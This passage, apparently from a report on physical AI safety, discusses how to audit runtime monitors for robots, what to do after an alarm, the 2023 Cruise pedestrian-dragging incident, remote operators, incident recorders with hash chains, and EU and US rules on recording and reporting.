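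Two monitors are more likely to have different blind spots if they use different sensors and methods. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with a learned perception system and a separate, deterministic one that takes over when a monitor detects an unfamiliar scene. Even such different systems can share hidden dependencies. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicated components may rely on the same calibration or power supply.

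### How to audit a monitor

An auditor can plant faults and record whether the monitor raises an alarm in time. The auditor might freeze a camera image, load an old map, fit worn finger pads or move a dummy hand into the robot's path. These tests require little access to the policy. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, as they were for Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that a monitor's evaluation depends strongly on how well the test data represent the threats it is meant to detect.

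Tests of a monitor should include some hazard types that its developers did not train it on or know about. If a monitor detects 95% of familiar collisions but only 20% of spills, which were absent from its training data, the 20% figure is a better guide to how well it will detect other unfamiliar hazards.

The auditor should also report results for each type of hazard, because an overall detection rate can hide a type that the monitor always misses. A monitor that detects all of 90 collisions and none of ten spills has an overall detection rate of 90%. *OGAM* (2026) gives a real example. Its monitor checks which objects a policy attends to, and it detected between 87% and 100% of failures across four policies. Most of the failures it did not detect were of one kind, in which the policy attended to the right object but the arm missed it.

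Trials with planted faults can also show how often two monitors miss the same faults. Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 200 planted faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss about two of the same faults, or 1% of the total. If both miss 12 of the same faults, the pair fails to detect 6%.

Finally, the auditor should make the monitor crash. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so the robot can seem to be working safely. To guard against this, engineers usually have the monitor send a regular "still running" signal to a separate device, which triggers the fallback when the signal stops. An auditor can test this by ending the monitor program or overloading its computer. The failure is harder to detect when the monitor keeps sending the signal while its analysis is stuck on an old image. Engineers can expose this by including in the signal the time of the last image the monitor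 finished checking.

### What benchmarks leave out

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ForesightSafety-VLA | Force, heat, clearance, spacing between two arms and the order of steps, in simulation | People, robots that move around, real hardware |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Eight limits on contact, handling and the arm itself, mostly in simulation | Distance to people, heat damage, actual spills |
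| FailBench | Whether a judge recognises task failure in finished recordings | Harm, and warnings given in time |
| HomeSafe-Bench | When a monitor warns of danger in made-up videos | Safe runs, and so false alarms |

ForesightSafety-VLA and SafeVLA-Bench grade policies, but researchers could run a monitor on the same episodes and compare its alarms with the safety labels. This would give a detection rate for safety violations instead of task failures, which is now scarce. The approach would work less well for sudden contact, because excessive force in SafeVLA-Bench's tabletop tasks typically lasted a single control step, with little gradual build-up to serve as a warning.

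None of the four benchmarks covers consent, wear over months or interactions among several robots, and none measures how often a policy and its monitor fail together. They also contain no injuries to real people, because no laboratory could ethically cause them. The nearest substitute is a force limit, such as the 200 newtons in SafeVLA-Bench. Fan and colleagues based this limit on the specification for contact between robots and people, but applied it to furniture and other objects in a simulator. A robot that stays below the limit when it bumps into a cupboard could still injure someone's eye.

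## What should the robot do after an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot's next action is safer than the one it was about to take. The robot has six main options, and whether each one is safe can change during a task.

| Response | When it is safe | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower speed reduces the danger, and there is still time to avoid it | A delivery robot crossing a road spends longer in front of traffic |
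| Stop | The robot is stable at rest and isn't trapping or threatening anyone | An arm stops with someone's hand pinned under it |
| Edit the action | The monitor has identified what is wrong, and the policy can carry on from the new position | A filter lifts an arm into a position that the policy never met in training |
| Return to an earlier state | The way back is clear, and the robot can reverse what it did | An arm backs into a person who has stepped behind it |
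| Switch controller | The backup can cope with the present state and doesn't share the fault | Both controllers use the same frozen camera image |
| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely until the answer arrives | A drone's battery runs out first |

Developers can also rank responses by severity. Cruise (2024), a driverless-taxi company, described such a scale for technical faults in a filing to Californian regulators. With a minor fault, the car kept working until the end of the day. With a more serious one, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. At the next level, it pulled over. If part of the main driving system failed, the car slowed gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and if all of it failed, the car stopped quickly in its lane. The ranking reflects how well the car can still drive, so a car at the last level has to stop where it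 is, even on a railway crossing.

### When stopping is dangerous

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, a drone that cuts its motors 20 metres up falls for two seconds and hits the ground at about 20 metres per second. Hovering is the closest it can get to stopping, but its battery limits how long it can hover. If the battery will last three more minutes and the nearest landing site is two minutes away, the drone has one minute to wait for instructions. It can't hover safely if the alarm concerns the sensor it uses to hold its position.

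A humanoid in mid-step has even less time. A simple model treats it as an upside-down pendulum, which can come to rest only if the robot puts its foot down at a distance

*x* = *v*√(*z*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass. Here *v* is the walking speed, *z* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the foot has to land 30 centimetres ahead. If the alarm freezes the joints while that foot is in the air, the robot falls forward, possibly onto the person whose approach set off the alarm. It has to finish the step before it can stop.

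If an arm is holding a pan of hot oil, the safest response depends partly on its gripper. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop the pan if an emergency stop cuts the power. A spring-closed gripper will keep hold of the pan, but it would also keep hold of a trapped finger. If the arm still works, the best response is usually to put the pan down on a clear surface, by a route that avoids people. If the alarm is about a failing joint, moving the pan may be more dangerous than holding it still.

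Engineers have to decide in advance how a robot should respond to an alarm at each stage of a task. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing these responses by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. For a humanoid, this would mean triggering alarms throughout the stride, because a robot that stops safely with both feet on the floor may fall if stopped at any other point.

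### How a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the neighbouring lane, in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with the pedestrian underneath. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the accident for Cruise, using Cruise's own data, and Cruise released a redacted version of the report.

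| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h. The taxi was doing 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane. This was the last moment at which braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi started to brake and steer because it had detected something in its path |
| 0 | The taxi hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and registered a collision |
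| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest |

The taxi tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided. Its software predicted whether either would enter the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent counts this as a contributing factor, though it concludes that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the impact in any case and that a human driver probably couldn't have either.

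The second movement was avoidable. After an impact, the software inferred which side of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in the laser scanners' view, so the software placed the pedestrian beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the prescribed response to this side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane.

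The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software tried to move the car to a better place to stop. The car dragged the pedestrian about six metres (20 feet), reaching 12 km/h. The pedestrian's legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A check for mechanical faults finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

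The software's error was about position, so better object recognition alone would not have prevented this. It had lost its classification of the pedestrian by the time of the impact, but when it chose a response to a collision, it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent notes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. A car could likewise stay still after any collision that might involve a person until somebody has checked underneath it. This would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that seems a minor drawback.

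In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, which could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground. It is harder to tell whether the accident influenced other companies' practice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped Waymo vehicle remotely, and that the same team handles crashes. Pulling over remains a common fallback when a driverless car loses contact with its operators. That is reasonable on an ordinary trip, but after a collision the car first has to make sure no one is underneath.

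### A framework for intervention and recovery

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose putting all of a robot's permissions and responses in a separate layer between the agent and the motors. The agent can only request a skill, such as grasping an object. Each skill comes with its required permissions, risk level, allowed environments and a way to undo it. For example, the robot undoes a grasp by letting go and pulling back.

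The layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its present environment. It then checks the details of the request and can allow, change or refuse it, or pass it to a person. For example, it might permit a grasp at lower force and speed when people share the room. While the skill runs, an "execution watcher" monitors signals such as force, speed, progress and the distance to people. If it detects a problem, the layer can pause the robot, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

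After an alarm, a recovery manager decides how to continue. It can retry a limited number of times, run a recovery skill, switch to a less risky mode or ask for help. The right choice depends on the setting. After a failed grasp, for example, it might retry automatically in simulation, but pause and ask for confirmation if a real robot is holding something fragile. People can also interrupt the robot at any time or take over, if the rules for that environment allow it.

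The team tested the framework in a simulator with a robot arm on a mobile base. Half the trials included a forbidden request, such as entering a closed zone. The other half included a problem during execution, such as too much force or a person coming too close. Separate tests measured recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path. The team ran 1,000 trials per task for each method.

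| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Violations that continued unsafely | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-stage check modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

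We can learn little about real monitors from the detection figures. The researchers set the simulated watcher's probability of detecting each violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment. These probabilities average 60%, so the result of 61.3% is close to what they put in. Fixed rules and the RoboGuard-style check scored zero because neither monitors execution. The watcher did worst at detecting people who came too close, at 24.8%, because it looked for them only in the environment set up for sharing space with people. A person who walks into a supposedly empty area therefore gets the least protection, though Qin and colleagues regard the low rate as a matter of calibration.

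The recovery results are more informative about the value of the design. In a separate comparison, removing the recovery manager cut successful recoveries from 93.0% to 31.1%. Returning to an earlier state succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some skills had no earlier state to return to. However, the recovery rate stayed at about 90% even when the team set the watcher's sensitivity to zero. A real robot can't recover from an undetected failure, so this rate must describe failures that had already reached the recovery manager. If detection and recovery were independent and their rates applied to the same problems, the framework would detect and recover from only about 56% of them (0.613 × 0.907).

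The test of human override has a similar limit. The layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval, but a random number generator supplied the approvals, so the experiment shows that the layer enforces decisions but doesn't test whether people would make good ones. If the layer itself crashes, the robot halts. Qin and colleagues concede that halting by default can itself cause failures when time is short, as it would for the humanoid in mid-step.

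A fallback that works today can also stop working after a software update. Qin and colleagues therefore checked whether each new version of a simulated arm's software could still abort safely and return to the old version before they activated it. With these checks, the arm completed 67.4% of tasks, compared with 72.9% without them, but the team activated no unsafe versions. Without the checks, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the sixth round. The team also tested rollback after a problem was detected, which succeeded about four times in five, but these tests measured only the software's recovery.

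### A person as the fallback

A remote operator needs time to understand a scene before giving useful advice. Exponent's report puts the response time of attentive drivers at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for expected hazards, and at two to three seconds for unexpected ones at night. If an operator who is already watching reacts in two to three seconds, a network delay of a quarter of a second each way raises the total to 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. A car at 36 km/h travels 25 to 35 metres in that time. An operator who has just opened the video feed also has to work out where the car is and what help it needs. For boats, this was estimated to take more than 20 seconds.

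In the Cruise accident, a remote operator with a stop button might have shortened the time the taxi dragged the pedestrian but couldn't have prevented the dragging. After the impact, the taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one remote operator saw and heard the impact, and another saw the taxi already pulling over.

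People are more useful for questions that can wait, such as whether a truck may pass an unusual road closure. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives that example in a letter to Senator Edward Markey. Its operators can advise a truck but can't drive it, and if nobody answers, the truck has to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This seems the right way to use people, because the truck's safety doesn't depend on a quick reply.

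How many robots one person can supervise depends on how often they ask for help. If operators should be busy for no more than a share *b* of their time, and each robot makes *r* requests an hour that take *m* minutes each, one operator can look after

*N* = 60*b*/(*rm*)

robots. With *b* = 0.5 and two minutes per request, this gives 15 robots if each asks once an hour, and 60 if each asks once every four hours.

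Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road, each could get at most 1.4 minutes of an operator's attention per hour. Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough, because nobody has published *r* or *m*. An average also doesn't show peaks in demand, such as during the San Francisco power cut, when many cars requested help at once.

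The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for these numbers. All seven refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies were somewhat more open about network delay. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds one way for operators in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up half of its operators. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla allows its operators to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h).

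The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no such limit for remote advice. For advice, network delay probably matters less than the wait between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it. Markey had also asked about that wait, which could easily be many times longer.

All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. As a counterexample, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. This case shows that a car can fail to reject a person's error, though not how often that happens. The office has announced legislation that would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and network delay, and require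 companies to report on remote assistance.

### Judging the whole loop

Unnecessary interventions can injure people too. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at ten metres per second when a false alarm makes it brake hard, at six metres per second squared. A driver 12 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Avoiding a crash would require a gap of 15 metres, so the driver hits the car at about six metres per second (22 km/h). On an empty road, the same alarm would only have annoyed the passengers.

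The best monitor for a robot depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Suppose that ten in 10,000 runs would end in an injury if the robot had no monitor. Monitor A detects 90% of these dangerous runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the safe ones. Monitor B detects only 70% but raises a false alarm in only 1% of the safe runs. With a crude emergency stop, the robot avoids injury after 80% of genuine alarms, but one false alarm in 100 injures someone. With a better fallback, it avoids injury after 90% of genuine alarms, and one false alarm in 1,000 injures someone.

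| | Injuries with the crude stop | Injuries with the better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Monitor B | 5.4 | 3.8 |

With monitor A and the crude stop, 2.8 injuries remain because the monitor missed the danger or the stop came too late, and about 500 false alarms cause five more. Monitor B is safer with the crude stop, although it detects less, but monitor A is safer with the better fallback. Improving the fallback also prevents more injuries than keeping the crude stop and switching to monitor B.

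This calculation assumes that a failed intervention is no worse than doing nothing, which was not true of the Cruise taxi. Its collision detector registered the impact, but the response then moved the car after it had already stopped. A test that counted only detections would have scored this as a success.

A fairer test would run the same robot through the same situations with and without its monitor, and count injuries or safety violations as well as completed tasks. The benchmark OSGuard made this comparison for software agents. Its guardrail judged most individual actions correctly but prevented few unsafe outcomes. For a robot, the test should include safe runs in which the researchers trigger false alarms at random moments. Otherwise, if the monitor is rarely wrong in the laboratory, they won't see what its mistakes would do.

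## What must be recorded, and who checks it?

Exponent's investigators could time the Cruise accident to within hundredths of a second because the taxi had stored its sensor data. A log of only the software's conclusions would have misled them, because the software had the pedestrian's position wrong. An outsider therefore needs both the sensor readings and the software's interpretation of them.

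### What a useful record contains

Or suggests one record for each decision about whether a proposed action may reach the motors. Each record contains the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the active constraints, the monitor's evidence, the decision and any fallback. The decision can be to authorize, modify or block the action, to switch to a fallback, or to ask a person. The record also needs software versions, because a later update may change the policy or the rules.

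The example below uses Or's warehouse robot, which needs 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. Here the robot has the clearance check it lacked before. The times, version numbers and response are made up.

| Part of the record | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Camera image and laser scan from 14:03:07.12, map from 09:40 | Whether the data were recent |
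| Instruction | "Move to the target pallet" | Whether the request was harmless |
| Proposed action | Speed up to 1.2 m/s, proposed at 14:03:07.21 | What the policy wanted to do |
| Estimated state | Aisle 6, moving at 0.9 m/s, 0.80 m of clear floor confirmed | Whether the estimate fits the laser scan |
| Active rules | Stopping distance must not exceed confirmed clearance | Whether the right rule applied |
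| Monitor output | 0.95 m needed, 0.80 m confirmed: modify, at 14:03:07.23 | Whether the monitor calculated correctly |
| Final action | 1.0 m/s commanded at 14:03:07.24, 0.98 m/s measured | Whether the motors obeyed |
| Software | Policy 4.2, monitor 2.1, rule set 12, random seed 88131 | Whether a rerun gives the same result |

The times matter because a correct decision can come too late. Or proposes measuring the share of invalid actions that a monitor stops before they take physical effect. If a monitor intervenes in 45 of 50 invalid actions but is late in five of those cases, it scores 80%. Without the times, an auditor could calculate only the 90% intervention rate.

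The random seed matters because some policies may produce a different movement if an auditor reruns them on the same images with different random numbers. The auditor also needs the same model weights, or a developer willing to run them. If the policy runs in the cloud, the developer must keep every old version for as long as someone might want to investigate it.

### A flight recorder for robots

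Large aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In 2017, the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. Some experimental robots have a separate program that checks whether an action is ethical. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that a recording of that program's internal states would help an investigator find out why it made a wrong decision.

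Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the recorder's contents, and many about the robot's operation. Each operating record can include a joint's commanded and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, and a decision with the reason for it. The recorder also stores the robot's clock time, in case it differs from the recorder's.

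Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use these records to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that a robot reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule.

The draft makes joint positions, sensor readings and decisions optional in an operating record. A robot could comply by storing little more than the time and a checksum, from which an investigator could learn almost nothing. The format also has no dedicated fields for the active rules or the monitor's output, although manufacturers can add their own.

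When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest record. The draft's example recorder holds 400 records, which would cover less than seven minutes at one record a second. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would have covered the whole Cruise accident, but would not show that a robot left a stove on 20 minutes before a fire. A robot that keeps working after an accident can also overwrite the evidence, so it should save a permanent copy when a collision happens.

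The ethical black box seems to have remained mostly a research tool. The draft standard's sample record comes from PyEBB, logging software run on a small humanoid robot called NAO at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winfield and colleagues planned to release a library of open-source implementations with the standard.

### How to reveal tampering

Under the draft standard, each record ends with a checksum, a short code that software computes from the record's contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so someone who alters a record could easily compute a matching code.

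A hash chain offers better protection. It uses a cryptographic hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reproduce with different data. The fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *recordᵢ*).

Suppose the robot has written 1,000 records and someone changes the clearance in record 500 from 0.8 to 1.8 metres. The fingerprint of record 500 changes, and so does every later one. The culprit could recompute them all, but if the robot had already sent the fingerprint of record 1,000 to its insurer, the new one would not match. A typical fingerprint is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about what happened in the house.

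If the robot sends a fingerprint once a day, someone could still alter that day's records before the fingerprint is sent. A recorder that overwrites old data must also keep the fingerprint of the last deleted record, or nobody can verify the oldest one that remains. A hash chain also preserves data that was wrong when it was recorded, such as an image of an empty aisle from a frozen camera.

### Storage and privacy

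Video takes up most of the storage. Suppose a household robot works eight hours a day and has four cameras, each producing five megabits of compressed video a second. It will generate 72 gigabytes of video a day, or about 26 terabytes a year. Twenty joint and force values, recorded 500 times a second at four bytes each, add only about 0.4 terabytes a year. Action chunks and monitor scores also take up little space.

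Keeping video only from around the time of an alarm is the obvious compromise, but it leaves no video of dangers that the monitor missed. If video from a small random sample of runs were also kept, an auditor could estimate how often the monitor misses a danger.

In homes, the same recordings can capture arguments, medical care and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. A robot could store distances and object labels instead of images and sound. This protects privacy much better, but the labels are the software's interpretation, and an error in that interpretation may have caused the accident. Encrypting the video and giving the household the key would preserve the evidence, but the household could then refuse to release it after an accident that was its own fault. It might be better to require two keys, one from the household and one from an independent body.

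### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will apply from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved the repeal of the old Machinery Directive from 14 January to 20 January. Machines already on the market under the old directive can stay on sale.

The official text on EUR-Lex contains three requirements about records:

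- A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings.
- A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.
- Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying autonomy must record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. These data must be kept for one year.

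The last requirement is the closest to a flight recorder, but it covers only the systems that ensure safety. A robot might therefore have to record why its safety software allowed a movement but not why its policy proposed it. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stopped learning before the robot was sold. Both kinds of log are "exclusively" for demonstrating compliance after a reasoned request from a national authority, so an injured person or an insurer would need another legal way to obtain them.

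The EU's AI Act has broader requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). They must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*).

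After a serious incident, a provider must report to the authorities as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines at 15 days after someone at the provider or the operator learns of the incident, ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. If a robot updates itself overnight, the provider will probably have to switch off updates right after an accident.

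Most of this will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the EU published on 24 July 2026, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes these duties (KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Only a few of the Act's articles still apply to AI in such products, and they do not include the duties on logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*).

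The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The amending text on EUR-Lex lists the AI Act's articles on keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting incidents, along with its technical requirements for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
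|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its one-year and five-year records |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for equivalent rules on machinery |

As of early December 2026, none of these recording duties applies to new robots yet. For about a year and a half after January 2027, robot makers may have to record safety decisions without yet being required by the AI Act to look for problems in the data or report serious incidents. Other product-safety laws will still apply.

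### Rules for automated vehicles

Driverless cars have had rules on incident reporting for longer. In the United States, NHTSA issued a standing order in 2021 that requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The June 2025 version gives them five days to report a crash that kills someone or sends someone to hospital, and allows monthly reports for many less serious crashes. The reports help the regulator find patterns across a fleet, but they leave out violations that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

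UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to store certain events, including when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must monitor safety incidents after sale and report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. The stored events can show whether a person or the software was driving, but they aren't detailed enough to explain why the software steered as it did.

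### Why certifying a learned component is hard

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set goals, and engineers usually rely on technical standards to meet them. In *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, Hsu (2026) argues that existing robot safety frameworks suit deterministic machines in controlled surroundings. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

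The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes consumer robots. It also suits humanoids poorly, because they can fall when a stop cuts their power. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, but it would not cover a humanoid that folds laundry in a home.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, is hard to apply to learned components. It has four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a safety function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. For software, engineers are expected to write down each requirement, trace it to the part of the program that fulfils it, and test that part. This method does not work for a neural network, which has no particular part that fulfils "do not hit a child". The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level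 2 and above.

Testing alone is slow. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours takes about three million hours without one. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years.

For now, makers can certify a conventional scanner and a simple backup controller, but these don't protect against dangers that only a learned model can detect.

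The Machinery Regulation allows learned safety functions, but a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorized to assess products) must assess them before sale. They are listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, and DEKRA's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that a notified body must be involved for everything in that part. Makers can assess machinery outside the annex themselves, so they have a reason to keep learned monitors out of the official safety system, even where one would detect more dangers than a scanner.

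### Who can check

| Who | What they can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Everything, including activations and results from the whole fleet | Has a financial interest in the answer |
| Operator, such as a warehouse | Alarms, video and the robot's surroundings | Usually can't inspect or rerun the policy |
| Insurer | Claims, plus any logs that the contract provides | Sees mainly accidents that cost money |
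| Regulator | Incident reports, and records it requests | Depends on the company to find and report problems |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the client allows, plus its own tests | The client may choose the auditor and limit the access |

Or recounts that California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after finding an unreasonable risk to the public and concluding that the company had misrepresented safety information. A regulator with direct access to tamper-evident records could rely less on a company's account.

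None of the rules described here requires a regulator, insurer or auditor to watch a robot live. The closest is the AI Act's requirement that operators monitor high-risk systems in use, which doesn't amount to constant supervision. The July 2026 amendment doesn't list this requirement among those the Commission must carry over to machinery, so robot operators may never have an equivalent duty.

Requiring outsiders to watch live would probably prevent few accidents, because people often react too slowly. Outsiders could do more with daily counts of each fleet's alarms, overrides and near misses, and the right to request the full records behind them. A regulator that received such counts for encounters with school buses could have spotted Waymo's illegal passes without waiting for a collision, provided the cars' software had flagged them as violations. Otherwise, only someone reviewing a random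 sample of the video would have found them.
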